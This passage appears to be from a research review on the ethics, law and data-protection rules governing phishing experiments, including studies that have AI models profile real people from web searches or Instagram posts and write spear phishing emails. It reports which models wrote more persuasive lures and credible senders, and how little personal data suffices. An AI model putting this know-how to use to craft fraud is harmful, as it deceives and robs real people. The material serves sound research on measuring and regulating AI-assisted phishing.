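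On Sunday 18 August 2024, the information security division of the University of California, Santa Cruz sent employees a phishing test with the subject line "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". The message described an employee who had caught the virus after visiting South Africa, according to Lookout, a local news site. The same day, the student health centre had to reassure everyone that there were no cases (UC Santa Cruz, *Phishing email with misleading health information*, 2024). The university's head of information security apologised and called the message inappropriate. In a letter to staff, *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, vice provost Hughey (2024) conceded that the topic had caused "unnecessary concern" and said the security team was reviewing its processes.

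Both were training exercises, and an ethics board would very likely have rejected either as a research study. But the security company Bitdefender reports that the Santa Cruz team based its email on a real phishing message it had spotted a few weeks earlier. Criminals were already using this lure, so a researcher who avoids it will not find out how well it works.

### Withdrawal against anonymity

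The right to withdraw data conflicts with anonymity, because a researcher who destroys the list of names early, to protect people from embarrassment or from their employers, can no longer tell whose data to delete. Schöps and colleagues kept their questionnaire anonymous by collecting no personal information, so they could not have removed a particular person's answers on request. That is reasonable for a questionnaire, because people choose whether to fill it in, but recipients of a live phishing experiment can only refuse afterwards, by withdrawing their data.

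The usual compromise is a deadline for withdrawals, perhaps a month after debriefing, when the researcher destroys the list. But a student who is ashamed of having clicked must still identify herself to withdraw. The researcher could avoid this by printing each student's random code in the debriefing letter and providing a web form that accepts the code without a name. In spear phishing studies, the email itself can identify the recipient, for example by mentioning a talk she gave last month, so the researcher must delete or heavily edit it as well as destroy the list. Other scientists then can't check what the AI wrote.

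Withdrawals could distort results if people who clicked were more likely to leave. If 100 of 1,000 recipients click and 20 of those who clicked withdraw, the measured click rate falls from 10% to 8.2% (80 of 980). In practice, few people seem to withdraw. Hardly anyone did at Indiana, and in the fake-warning experiment only 4 of 769 participants withheld their data from the results. Those four still let the researchers use the data privately to check that leaving it out had not changed the findings, and other studies could offer the same option.

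### What the norms keep out of experiments

The rule against severe distress excludes many themes that fraudsters rely on. A researcher can't tell a woman that her son is in hospital, write to a widower about his late wife's estate or offer an emergency loan to somebody who is behind with the rent. Researchers can't feign romance either, because the recipient would have to become attached to a person who doesn't exist. The requirement to debrief early rules out long contact, which would prolong the deception. Repeated pressure would break both rules, because each demand adds to the distress and delays the debriefing.

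The evidence on emotion is mixed, so it is unclear whether leaving out the cruellest lures makes phishing look less dangerous than it is. In a study of 153 people, scientists at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported a link between a form of workplace stress and responding to a simulated phishing email (PNNL, 2023). Weidhaas, von Preuschen and Distler (2026), in *I didn’t know I would be this excited not to be scammed*, observed and interviewed 41 people during a simulated attack and found that negative emotions led participants to stop and detect it. Those who fell for it had treated the message as a problem to solve and felt good once they had handed over their data. Neither study compared a frightening lure with a dull one in people's ordinary inboxes.

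The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much AI helps attackers. If fear stops people from checking, a badly written message about a relative in hospital may do nearly as well as a polished one. For example, the hospital message might catch 20% of recipients when a novice writes it alone and 22% when he uses AI, while a dull notice about a full mailbox might catch 5% and 10%. An experiment that used only dull notices would then overstate AI's effect on frightening messages. If fear makes people look more closely, as Weidhaas and colleagues' participants did, good writing matters more and the same experiment would understate AI's effect.

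The direction is clearer for long contact. A fraudster who feigns romance may have to write to each victim every day for weeks, so his time limits how many he can deceive. If a novice can keep up five such conversations alone and a hundred with AI, and 2% of them end in a loss either way, he harms an average of 0.1 people without AI and 2 with it. But an experiment that sends single emails and compares click rates would find no uplift. Anybody can schedule simple reminders without AI, but answering a hesitant victim's questions takes time that AI would save.

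The norms probably lead researchers to underestimate what AI adds to fraud, mainly because they exclude long contact with recipients. For one-off emails, the error may be small and could go in either direction. kc asks what would be wrong with having only conservative figures for people's vulnerability to phishing, since even those could persuade policymakers to act. That is a fair point about vulnerability in general, but underestimating what AI adds could lead a company to release a system in the belief that it gives fraudsters little help.

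## Fraud, computer-misuse and impersonation law

An ethics board's approval does not protect a researcher from prosecution or a lawsuit. A board can waive the consent that research regulations require, but it cannot waive the criminal law or give permission on behalf of the student who receives a lure or the bank whose name appears on it. Approval might help in court, because a protocol written before the study is some evidence that the researcher never meant to steal anything.

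*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) examines how American fraud law applies to research that relies on deception. Xiao and colleagues came to the subject while planning to test websites' age checks. They had made sure they would not gain unauthorised access to any system, but then realised that showing the websites false identity documents might count as fraud. They observe that many academics never consider the legal risk of their work, or assume that the ethics board has dealt with it.

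### Wire fraud

The broadest of the federal fraud laws is the wire fraud statute, which usually carries a maximum sentence of twenty years. According to Xiao and colleagues, a prosecutor must show four things:

1. The defendant made a material deception, meaning a falsehood that matters to the victim's decision.
2. The defendant intended to defraud.
3. The defendant used an interstate wire, radio or television communication, which can include the internet.
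4. The scheme, had it succeeded, would have deprived the victim of money or property.

The words "had it succeeded" matter for researchers, because they mean that a scheme can be a crime even if nobody falls for it.

Suppose the university team that sends students an overdue-book notice is choosing between three protocols. In a click count, the server records only that a student followed the link. In a form count, the team's original plan, the copied login page records only that the student submitted something. In a password capture, the page stores what the student typed.

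All three protocols probably involve an interstate communication. Some courts infer one when the relevant server is outside the state, and others count any message sent over the internet as one.

All three also involve a deception that is probably material. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes two tests that the Supreme Court mentioned in May 2025 without choosing between them. The first treats a falsehood as material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it when deciding what to do. A lure's false sender will nearly always meet that test, because the researcher picked it to make people click. The second test requires the falsehood to go to the essence of the parties' bargain. That test is hard to apply to a library notice because there is no bargain.

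Early phishing researchers argued that their studies were not fraud because they lacked the necessary intent. Jakobsson and Myers wrote in 2006 that defrauding somebody means taking advantage of them, and that researchers do not intend to benefit from any advantage they gain. Xiao and colleagues think the issue is much more complicated, because a researcher can obtain property through deception without making any money. Jakobsson was less confident by 2008, when he and his co-authors wrote that if a study is identical to reality, "the study itself constitutes a real-world fraud attempt".

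The three protocols differ most in whether the researcher is trying to obtain property. In *Ciminelli* (2023), prosecutors argued that a developer who conspired to rig the bidding for construction contracts had deprived the organisation awarding them of information it needed to control its assets. The Supreme Court rejected this theory because such information is not a traditional form of property. By the same reasoning, a student who clicks on a false notice loses the chance to make an informed decision, but not property. Counting clicks therefore provides very little basis for a fraud charge.

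Counting form submissions is nearly as safe if the password never reaches the researcher, as when the page deletes it in the student's browser before sending anything. If the server instead receives the passwords and then discards them, the team has held 200 passwords, perhaps for a fraction of a second, and may later have to prove that it kept none of them.

Password capture is harder to defend because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter* (1987) that a company's confidential business information can be property. In that case, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had leaked the contents of forthcoming articles to investors. A federal trial court in California has since applied the holding to Twitter's confidential information about its users' accounts. An employer could argue that the passwords to its payroll system are also property.

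A more recent ruling weakens that argument in some states. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in New York vacated the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive at the online marketplace OpenSea who had used confidential company information to trade digital collectibles (Mayer Brown, *Second Circuit Vacates NFT “Insider Trading” Conviction in United States v. Chastain*, 2025). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, prosecutors must now show that the information had commercial value to the company. That standard might cover a payroll password but probably not a student's library password.

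A researcher who stores passwords and never uses them could also cite *Czubinski* (1997), in which an appeals court held that browsing confidential files out of curiosity was not a scheme to defraud. Xiao and colleagues warn that it would be hard to prove that nobody used the information, and that courts elsewhere may not follow the ruling.

They are more hopeful about *Desnick* (1995), in which television reporters took hidden cameras into an eye clinic. The appeals court rejected the fraud claim partly because the reporters' only scheme was to expose bad practices. The ruling seems less useful to phishing researchers than to people who investigate companies, because the clinic's owners were accused of wrongdoing, whereas a student who types her password into a fake page has only made a mistake.

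A team that tried to measure real losses would face the greatest legal risk. Suppose it asked recipients to pay a fake two-dollar library fine and refunded everyone the next day. In *Kousisis* (May 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a fraud conviction over painting work that a contractor had won by lying about its supplier, even though the customer was satisfied with the painting. The statute requires an aim of obtaining money or property, but does not require economic loss. The refund would therefore be a poor defence. The team would have to argue that its plan to return the money shows no intent to defraud, and few universities would want to test that argument in court.

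### How legal advice favours counting clicks

Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to get permission where they can, to use no more deception than the study needs, and to avoid obtaining anything of value. The advice is sensible, but a phishing researcher who follows all of it will tend to be limited to counting clicks inside a single organisation.

Permission from the target of the research removes most of the legal risk. In a phishing study the target is the recipient, whom the researcher cannot ask beforehand. The closest substitute is permission from the organisation that runs the mail system, which can authorise the emails and the use of its own name, but not the use of anyone else's. The researcher can therefore imitate the organisation's payroll office but not the employees' bank. An organisation that gives permission may also try to influence the research, and Xiao and colleagues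 urge researchers to stay independent.

They suggest limiting deception by copying film-makers, whose fake passports and banknotes are convincing only on camera. A phishing lure can't be limited this way, because it has to convince someone in an ordinary inbox. A researcher can invent a bank instead of imitating a real one, but no recipient will have an account there, so the lure will be much less effective.

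A researcher testing a security system can avoid obtaining anything of value by learning only whether the system would have let an intruder in. Similarly, a researcher testing people can count submitted forms, which shows only that they would have handed something over. Unlike the Indiana researchers' login check, this count cannot distinguish a real password from an insult typed by a suspicious student. Counting clicks is safer still but reveals even less about whether an attack would have succeeded.

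Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz observed logins without seeing any passwords. They studied messages between users of an auction site they called "rOnl", which is eBay in a simple letter-substitution cipher. Their link led to the genuine site, where recipients had to log in to answer, so a reply showed the researchers that the recipient had logged in. On average the messages succeeded with 11% of users. The researchers wrote that a real attack would have left them open to lawsuits from the site, "and rightly so".

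Their method depended on a quirk in the site's messaging system, so few other researchers could use it. It avoided handling passwords but still involved impersonation, because the researchers forged the sender's address. They told eBay only afterwards. According to the trade publication ARN, eBay officials reacted positively, although the company did not run such experiments on its own customers for public-relations reasons. The researchers could not have been sure of that reaction beforehand, and another company might have reacted differently.

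### Other American laws

Phishing researchers have to consider more than fraud law. Burstein wrote in *Conducting Cybersecurity Research Legally and Ethically* that the main legal obstacle for security researchers was working out which of many complex statutes applied to a project, and that outright bans were a lesser problem. That is still a fair description of phishing research in the United States.

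**Computer misuse.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one has. It has no exemption for research. A student who follows a link visits the researcher's own server, so counting clicks and form submissions raises little difficulty. Logging in to the student's account with a captured password could violate the Act unless the organisation that runs the system had agreed to it.

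The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren* (2021), holding that people who have access to a computer do not violate it merely by using that access for a purpose the owner forbids. A researcher who copies addresses from a staff directory she is allowed to read, against the directory's rules, therefore faces less legal risk than she did before the ruling.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Xiao and colleagues doubt whether this changed much in practice. The policy helps phishing researchers even less than other security researchers, because it does not cover wire fraud and cannot stop a state prosecutor or a private company from acting. Its definition of good-faith research also comes from a copyright exemption written for people who look for flaws in devices and software, so a study of whether people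 believe an email does not fit it easily.

**State anti-phishing laws.** In 2004 a commentator on the legal site FindLaw complained that federal laws dealt with phishing mainly after someone had lost money. California responded the next year with a statute that applies earlier. It prohibits using the internet to induce people to provide identifying information, such as a password or card number, by posing as a business without its approval.

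The California law applies as soon as the researcher asks for information, whereas wire fraud depends largely on what the researcher tries to obtain. A form count that uses an imitation of a bank's login page could therefore violate the California law even if the page deletes every password entered. A click count that leads to a blank page or an explanation is much safer.

The statute also lets an affected website or trademark owner seek $500,000 if its actual damages are lower, and individuals can seek at least $5,000 per violation. In a study with thousands of recipients, the potential liability could be very large. In *California Anti-Phishing Law*, Goldman reads the statute as going further than trademark law, so a company might be able to sue over an imitation that infringed no trademark.

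Trademark law mainly concerns the use of a name or logo to sell something, so a university researcher who imitates a brand has a reasonable defence. Copying a company's login page may also infringe its copyright. Posing as a federal official to obtain money, documents or anything of value is a separate crime, so a lure that impersonates the tax office carries more legal risk than one that impersonates a shop.

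Federal identity-theft laws cover the use of another person's identifying details in connection with certain other crimes. If a court decided that a lure was fraudulent, using the name of a recipient's friend, as the Indiana researchers did, could therefore make the offence more serious. An invented sender avoids this problem but removes the effect the Indiana team wanted to measure.

The CAN-SPAM Act prohibits false sender information in commercial email. A test phishing email that poses as an overdue-book notice advertises nothing, so the Act probably does not apply to it. One that offers a fake shop voucher looks much more like an advertisement, and the researcher would have to argue that its real purpose was research.

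**AI providers' terms of use.** AI companies commonly forbid customers to write phishing messages with their models. Breaking these terms is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime, and Xiao and colleagues note that a company can typically recover close to zero damages from a researcher. But the company can close the researcher's account without going to court, as Meta did to New York University researchers who were studying its handling of political advertisements.

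Researchers can avoid depending on a provider by running an open model on their own machines, as Czybik and colleagues did. However, some open models also come with restrictions on use, and an open model may be weaker than the best commercial ones. With a provider's written permission for the study, researchers can use its strongest model, but the provider then has some influence over a study of how dangerous its own product is.

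### The United Kingdom and Germany

The Fraud Act 2006, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes it a crime to dishonestly try to deceive somebody, intending to make a gain, cause a loss or expose somebody to a risk of loss. The gain or loss must be in money or other property, but it can be temporary. As in the United States, the deception does not have to succeed.

English judges have taken a narrower view of property than the US Supreme Court took in *Carpenter*. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained an exam paper in advance, and the court held that the confidential information in it was not property that could be stolen. That was a theft case, but it suggests that a captured password is not property either. A prosecutor could still argue that storing passwords exposes people to a risk of loss, but would have to show that the researcher intended that risk and was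 not just careless.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access to programs and data. Like its American counterpart, it has little bearing on an email or a click, but it clearly applies if a researcher logs in to somebody's account without permission.

Fraud under section 263 of the German criminal code requires a deception that damages somebody's assets, committed to obtain an unlawful financial benefit. Section 202a covers access to protected data, and section 202c covers obtaining passwords in preparation for such access. A researcher who stores passwords but never plans to log in should fall outside all three sections.

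Germany's Section 269 is a bigger problem for researchers. It prohibits creating or using data that would be a forged document if it were on paper, in order to deceive people in legal dealings. An email in a real bank's name that asks customers to confirm their details arguably falls under this ban even if the researcher only counts clicks, so inventing the sender would offer more protection than limiting what is recorded.

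The table applies these laws to a lure that uses a real bank's name without permission. Its entries are interpretations of the statutes, since no court in the three countries seems to have ruled on such an experiment.

| What the researcher does | US federal law | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts clicks | Wire fraud unlikely | Fraud unlikely | Fraud unlikely; forgery of data arguable |
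| Stores passwords but never uses them | Wire fraud arguable | Fraud unlikely unless the researcher intends a loss or a risk of loss | Fraud unlikely; forgery of data arguable |
| Logs in with a stored password | Computer misuse | Computer misuse | Unlawful access to data |
| Takes a small payment and refunds it | Wire fraud a serious risk | Fraud a serious risk | Fraud arguable |

The UK committed in late 2025 to revising the Computer Misuse Act, according to *Above the Parapets*, a 2026 post by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. The German justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 that would have protected people who access a system to find and report a security flaw, but the governing coalition collapsed within days.

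These proposals were mainly meant to help people who look for flaws in computer systems. A phishing researcher who never breaks into anything gains little from a defence to hacking. She would need a defence to fraud or forgery, which is harder to draft because a real fraudster could also claim to be testing people.

### What courts have decided and what researchers fear

No prosecutor appears to have charged an academic over a phishing experiment, although critics of the Indiana study called for charges. According to Xiao and colleagues, the best-known use of wire fraud law against research activity was the prosecution of Aaron Swartz. He had downloaded many articles from the academic library JSTOR, and prosecutors argued that he committed fraud by disguising his computer's identity. He died before trial, so no court ruled on that argument.

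The lack of prosecutions is reassuring, but it does not establish that live phishing experiments are legal, because researchers have designed their studies to avoid the riskiest conduct and prosecutors have had few clear targets. The rulings on reporters, contractors and company insiders are the best available guide, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far they apply to a researcher who deceives students.

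American courts have also given researchers some protection under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In 2018 a federal court accepted that academics have an interest in harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to websites. But the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that the First Amendment does not protect speech used to commit fraud. The 2018 case also involved lying to websites, and a judge may be less sympathetic to researchers who lie to people.

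Researchers have worried about prosecution since the first phishing experiments. In 2008 Christopher Soghoian, then a doctoral student at Indiana University, presented four case studies of phishing research. According to a Harvard CRCS notice for one of his talks, they covered both the steps researchers had taken to avoid legal trouble and the risks they had been unable to avoid. He warned that some live studies, including work by Jakobsson, could count as fraud, but Xiao and colleagues point out that he analysed fraud only as part of computer-misuse law. He also raised trespass to chattels, a civil claim for interfering with somebody's property, such as a mail server.

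Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the US and UK who had experienced legal risk and 8 professionals who support such researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park had publicly invited anyone who had ever needed to think seriously about legal risk to come forward, so the interviews can show what legal trouble is like but not how common it is.

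Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that participants mentioned contract law more often than any other risk. The CFAA came next, followed by copyright rules on bypassing technical protections, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Fraud may rank last because most participants worked on computer systems or online platforms, where deceiving people is less central than in phishing research.

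Some participants had abandoned projects or whole areas of research, while others had carried on despite the risk. Pisaniello and colleagues mention one who spent many months in jail, and *Above the Parapets* refers to convictions that were later overturned. Both accounts omit the field of research to protect the participants' identities, so these cases are not evidence that anyone has been jailed for a phishing study.

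Most legal trouble is much less serious than prison. In *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, Park and Albert (2024) explain that companies often decide against suing because of the cost and bad publicity, but occasionally sue to deter others even when they expect to lose. In *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, half of the respondents had received at least one legal threat. Most respondents who had received any kind of threat did not retract or change their work. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that merely appearing on a client's behalf often made a company back down.

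A legal threat can still harm a researcher before any case reaches court. One of Park and Thomas's participants, threatened over research done in graduate school, was too frightened to eat and lost weight. The danger is also greater for some researchers. Xiao and colleagues contrast a tenured professor with a graduate student on a visa, who might have to leave the country after a fraud conviction.

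Park and Albert note that institutions often prefer to avoid risk even when a research activity is common and probably legal, especially if their lawyers know little about security research. Park and Thomas's participants had more bad experiences than good with university lawyers, and one stressed that those lawyers are there to protect the university. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were much happier with the result.

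A cautious university lawyer may therefore limit phishing research more than any court has. The lawyer has little to gain by approving a study that imitates a bank and records whether people submit a form, while a study that uses the university's own name and counts only clicks looks easy to defend. Researchers who accept that change can run their study, but they no longer learn how people respond to a stranger posing as their bank.

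## Personal data and AI-written spear phishing

A researcher who invents a sender and counts only clicks avoids most problems with fraud law. Spear phishing also raises a data protection problem, because the researcher must learn about the recipient before writing to her. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as the researcher looks her up, even if no email is sent.

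The GDPR makes some exceptions for scientific research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explains them in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The exceptions cover only genuine research, and the draft lists six signs of it, including a systematic method, adherence to ethical standards and results that outsiders can check. A university study written for publication should qualify, but a security company's phishing test on a client's staff probably would not if the company kept the results for its sales team.

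### One person's data, from search to deletion

Suppose a public university in Germany wants to send AI-written spear phishing emails to 3,000 of its employees. One of them is Lena, who manages a chemistry laboratory. The research team plans to use the method Czybik and colleagues used at the Technical University of Braunschweig (TU Braunschweig). Czybik's team searched the web for each recipient's email address, kept the first five results, and used AI models to pick out information about the recipient, condense it into a profile and write an email based on that profile.

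Article 35 requires the team to do an impact assessment before its first search if the project is likely to create a high risk to people. The assessment is a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them. Large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health data, always requires one. The team may not want any health data, but it can't know what a web search on 3,000 people will return, so it would be wise to do the assessment anyway.

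The search needs a legal basis under Article 6. Asking Lena for consent would warn her about the experiment. A private institute could rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against hers, and the EDPB says research can often carry significant weight in that balance. Public authorities can't use legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a public university would normally rely on the public interest, which requires a law that authorises its research. An ethics board's waiver of consent doesn't supply this legal basis, because consent to take part in research is legally separate from consent to the use of personal data.

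The GDPR protects information about identifiable people whether or not it is secret, so it isn't enough for the team to reply that everything about Lena is already online. Her staff page exists so that students and colleagues can reach her. Her job, her half-marathon times and a talk she gave at a school appear on different websites, none of which published a profile combining them, and she has little reason to expect that anyone will compile one.

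Article 9 also prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership and a few other matters unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". According to the EDPB, this takes a deliberate act by that person, so a researcher who uses social media must check that users chose to make their posts public and that the platform did not do it by default. If a union newsletter names Lena as a delegate, the exception does not cover that fact, because the union published it. If she once wrote publicly about her diabetes, the exception still does not cover the rest of her medical history.

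The prohibition also covers sensitive facts that a model infers. A team that asked for a romantic lure would be asking the model to guess whom Lena is attracted to. Explicit consent would make this lawful but spoil the experiment. National law can also permit the use of sensitive data in research, and the EDPB lists a section of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act as an example. A simpler precaution is to have the model leave sensitive details out of the profile, although the model has to read them to do so.

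Profiles can also be wrong, and Czybik and colleagues report that their models sometimes combined details about people with similar names. If Lena's profile includes a namesake's charity work, the team holds data about a second woman without knowing it, and so can't inform her.

Article 14 requires the team to tell people when it has obtained their data from somewhere else. The EDPB also applies it to data that researchers derive, which would include the profile. The notice is normally due within a month, or with the first message if the team uses the data to contact the person. In a phishing study the first message is the lure, so the team would have to send an explanation with it.

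The article lifts this duty where telling people would seriously impair the research. The EDPB accepts that this exception can justify "covert research", but wants researchers to use it only where strictly necessary and with safeguards such as ethical review. Researchers should also publish general information about the project, or inform each person once this can no longer harm the study. A debriefing letter can therefore serve as the notice, provided it tells Lena where the team found her data.

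The click record is harder to deal with because Lena's click is arguably data that the team collects directly from her, which puts it under Article 13. That article requires notice at the time of collection, and only Article 14 has an exception for covert research. Unless national law relaxes the notice requirement, the team's best option is to make the clicks anonymous. At TU Braunschweig, each link contained a random string, and the researchers analysed clicks only in aggregate. Such a record is anonymous only if the string reveals nothing except which kind of lure somebody received and the server doesn't log IP addresses.

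Article 89 of the GDPR makes the research exceptions conditional on safeguards, especially using anonymous or coded data where that is enough. Czybik and colleagues stored the addresses and profiles on their own secured servers and committed to deleting them permanently once the study ended. The GDPR doesn't always require deletion so early, since researchers may keep data so that others can reproduce their results. The EDPB warns researchers not to delete contact details if they expect to reuse the data, because they could then no longer inform the people concerned. The team should at least send the debriefing letters before it destroys the list.

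If Lena asks the team to erase her data during the study, the team can refuse only if losing the data would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. That is hard to argue when the study has 3,000 participants, but easier when it has thirty.

### Where the European rules stand in late 2026

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 15 April 2026 and closed the public consultation on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*. It appears not to have issued a final version by early December. The draft shows how regulators are inclined to read the law, but its details could still change.

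The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR itself. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to Muldowney and O'Hara's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the Commission wanted to define scientific research in the GDPR, confirm that it can be a legitimate interest, make it easier to reuse existing data and relax some duties to inform people.

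Member states disagreed about how much of this to keep. Their first draft dropped the definition of research, and the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, added a new proposal on research because several governments had asked for one.

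The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council supports a definition of scientific research and exemptions from certain duties. Its position would also create a single EU list of high-risk uses of data, which should make it clearer when a phishing team needs an impact assessment.

None of this is law yet. As of October, the European Parliament had not adopted its own position, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations would start only once it had. Heads of government called in March for agreement before the end of 2026, according to a Council of the EU document, but that deadline now looks optimistic. Until the institutions agree, phishing researchers have to follow the GDPR as it stands. They would benefit most if the final text extended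 the exception for covert research to data collected directly from people, which would include click records.

### American practice and the Instagram study

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so an academic who collects personal data there answers mainly to an ethics board. The Common Rule protects identifiable private information, which mostly excludes posts that anyone can read. The Indiana board, for example, exempted the collection of students' social-network data.

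Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, used public posts on a larger scale. In July 2024 they obtained a list of 10,000 public Instagram accounts through CrowdTangle, a research tool run by Instagram's owner, Meta, and chose 200 at random. They collected up to 20 posts per account from the preceding year, 3,268 in all, and had the commercial model GPT-4o describe the pictures. Five AI models then wrote 17,916 phishing emails. The researchers sent none of them, and they cite this, along with the fact that users had made the posts public, to defend the data collection. Their ethics board approved the part of the study in which paid participants rated some of the emails.

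A European team would need more than those two grounds. The exception for covert research would be very hard to invoke, because none of the 200 account holders will receive a lure and telling them about the study would not spoil it. The EDPB describes a comparable study of public profiles in which the researchers inform people through the platform and let them object. Posts also contain other people's data. For example, "My mother starts chemotherapy on Monday" is health data about the mother, who did not write the post. The GDPR can also apply to American researchers who monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

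Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts per person, based on how much each further post added. Entropy, which here reflects how varied the words in the posts are, was hardly rising by the tenth post. The main categories mentioned, such as people and organisations, levelled off between the eighth and twelfth posts. However, each new post still added 0.4 to 0.8 new names or other specific items, with no sign of running out.

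The figure therefore describes the information in the posts, not how many posts a convincing lure requires. Nobody compared lures written from three posts with lures written from fifteen. The emails typically used only one or two true details, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the models made up most of the other names and places. Two or three well-chosen posts might be enough for an email like that.

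### What each way of complying costs

The researchers at TU Braunschweig ran their AI models locally, partly because of the university's privacy requirements. The GDPR would not necessarily have ruled out a commercial model. A provider can act as a "processor", which handles the data only on the university's instructions and under a contract, though extra rules apply if the data leave Europe. If the provider used Lena's profile for its own purposes, it would be breaking the rules and would become legally responsible for that use. Running the models locally avoids that risk, but the researchers still sent the email addresses to Google's search service.

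The main cost is a weaker model. Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a small group of people who had consented, and it produced better profiles than the local models did. The Instagram study offers a broader comparison, in which three AI judges decided whether each email had certain qualities:

| Model that wrote the emails | Type | Persuasive | Credible sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Commercial | 99.7% | 87.7% |
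| Claude 3 Haiku | Commercial | 98.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Commercial | 97.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 7B | Open | 96.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | Open | 78.5% | 57.3% |

The open models, which a university can run itself, did worst at inventing a believable sender. Llama sometimes signed its emails with names like "OutdoorEnthusiast". The table is weak evidence of how large the gap is today, because AI judges may not flag the same emails as suspicious that human readers would, and all five models are now old.

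Running models locally probably makes AI look less capable than it would be for a criminal using a good commercial model. In TU Braunschweig's results, a human researcher with the same public information achieved more than twice the AI's click rate, which suggests that the AI had room to improve. Czybik and colleagues treat the human's rate as an upper bound for better models. That seems too confident, since the human had only seven minutes per target and a strong model might well do better.

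Local models are a fair test of the threat from criminals who avoid commercial services to stay hidden. To learn about criminals who do use commercial services, a university could recruit a few hundred volunteers, randomly assign them emails from a local or a commercial model, and use the difference in results to interpret its larger study.

Deletion has no effect on the click rate, but afterwards nobody can tell whether a disappointing email was due to a poor search.

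Heiding and colleagues could use commercial models because their participants had signed up. These volunteers supplied their affiliation and field of work, which probably makes the AI look more capable than if it had started from an email address alone. The advantage is smaller compared with an attacker who already knows where the target works, as anyone with the target's work email address usually does. Knowing the field helps most when the target has a common name.

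It is less clear that fuller profiles of the volunteers helped. At TU Braunschweig, the people with the most public information were the least likely to click on AI-written spear phishing. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased and strayed from the facts, which made the emails less personal. A stronger model might handle the extra material better. Still, a short profile of the right person may be more useful than a long one that includes details about someone else with the same name.

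European researchers who copied this design would have trouble with the cover story. Under the GDPR, consent covers only the purposes people have been told about, so someone who agrees to receive marketing emails has not consented to the use of their data for phishing research. The researchers would need another legal basis, such as the public interest, and could still treat the volunteers' agreement as an ethical safeguard.

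**Unsent lures based on public posts.** Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues could include themes that ethics rules largely keep out of live experiments, such as feigned romance and grief, because the account holders would never see the emails. They also had a year of posts about holidays, birthdays and opinions to draw on, which is richer material than a staff page. However, they did not test any email on its intended recipient. Participants rated the emails less suspicious than real phishing, but they were reading about strangers and couldn't notice when a personal detail was wrong. The target would know at once that she had never belonged to the running club mentioned in an email.

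The study also skips the step of matching Instagram accounts to email addresses, which real attackers would have to do. An account doesn't necessarily reveal its owner's email address, and attackers can match it to the wrong person. The sample also excludes people with private accounts. For all these reasons, the study probably overstates how capable AI would be against an average person.

The GDPR doesn't apply to invented people, so researchers can give fictitious profiles to any model. Researchers at TU Braunschweig had GPT-4o generate such profiles with matching emails, then trained a local model on them to write better-structured messages. The local model thus benefited from a commercial one that never received an employee's profile.

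Invented targets are too easy a test of what AI can do. A made-up profile is usually tidy and contains the kind of detail a good lure needs, while a real search returns outdated pages and other people with the same name. An experiment with invented targets can show that a model writes well from good notes, but this overstates what the model could do with the scattered information online about a real person. The experiment also can't measure clicks, because no real person receives the message.

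## From delivery to loss: what each outcome shows

A lure can fail at several points before it does harm. A spam filter may stop it. The recipient may never open it, or may open it and ignore the link, or follow the link and then close the page. Most studies observe only some of these steps, and the steps they measure can change which lure looks more dangerous.

For an attack that steals passwords through a fake login page, the chance that one lure causes a loss is a product of five probabilities:

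P(loss) = P(delivered) × P(opened | delivered) × P(clicked | opened) × P(entered | clicked) × P(loss | entered)

Each factor after the first is a share of the people who reached the previous step. "Entered" means the recipient typed credentials, usually a username and password, into the page and submitted them. The steps form an outcome ladder. The formula is exact only if victims can't skip a step, so it doesn't fit attacks in which the victim calls a phone number in the email or clicks a link that installs malware without asking for a password.

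Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, measured the steps between delivery and loss in an exercise with 9,129 employees of a large public university. The simulated emails bypassed the university's filters, so delivery was nearly certain. Of the recipients, 50.3% opened the email. Of those who opened it, 22.9% clicked, and of those who clicked, 44.0% entered data, so 5.1% of all recipients entered data. The click rate was 11.5% of messages sent but 22.9% of messages opened, so readers need to know each study's denominator before comparing click rates.

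### What each step records and misses

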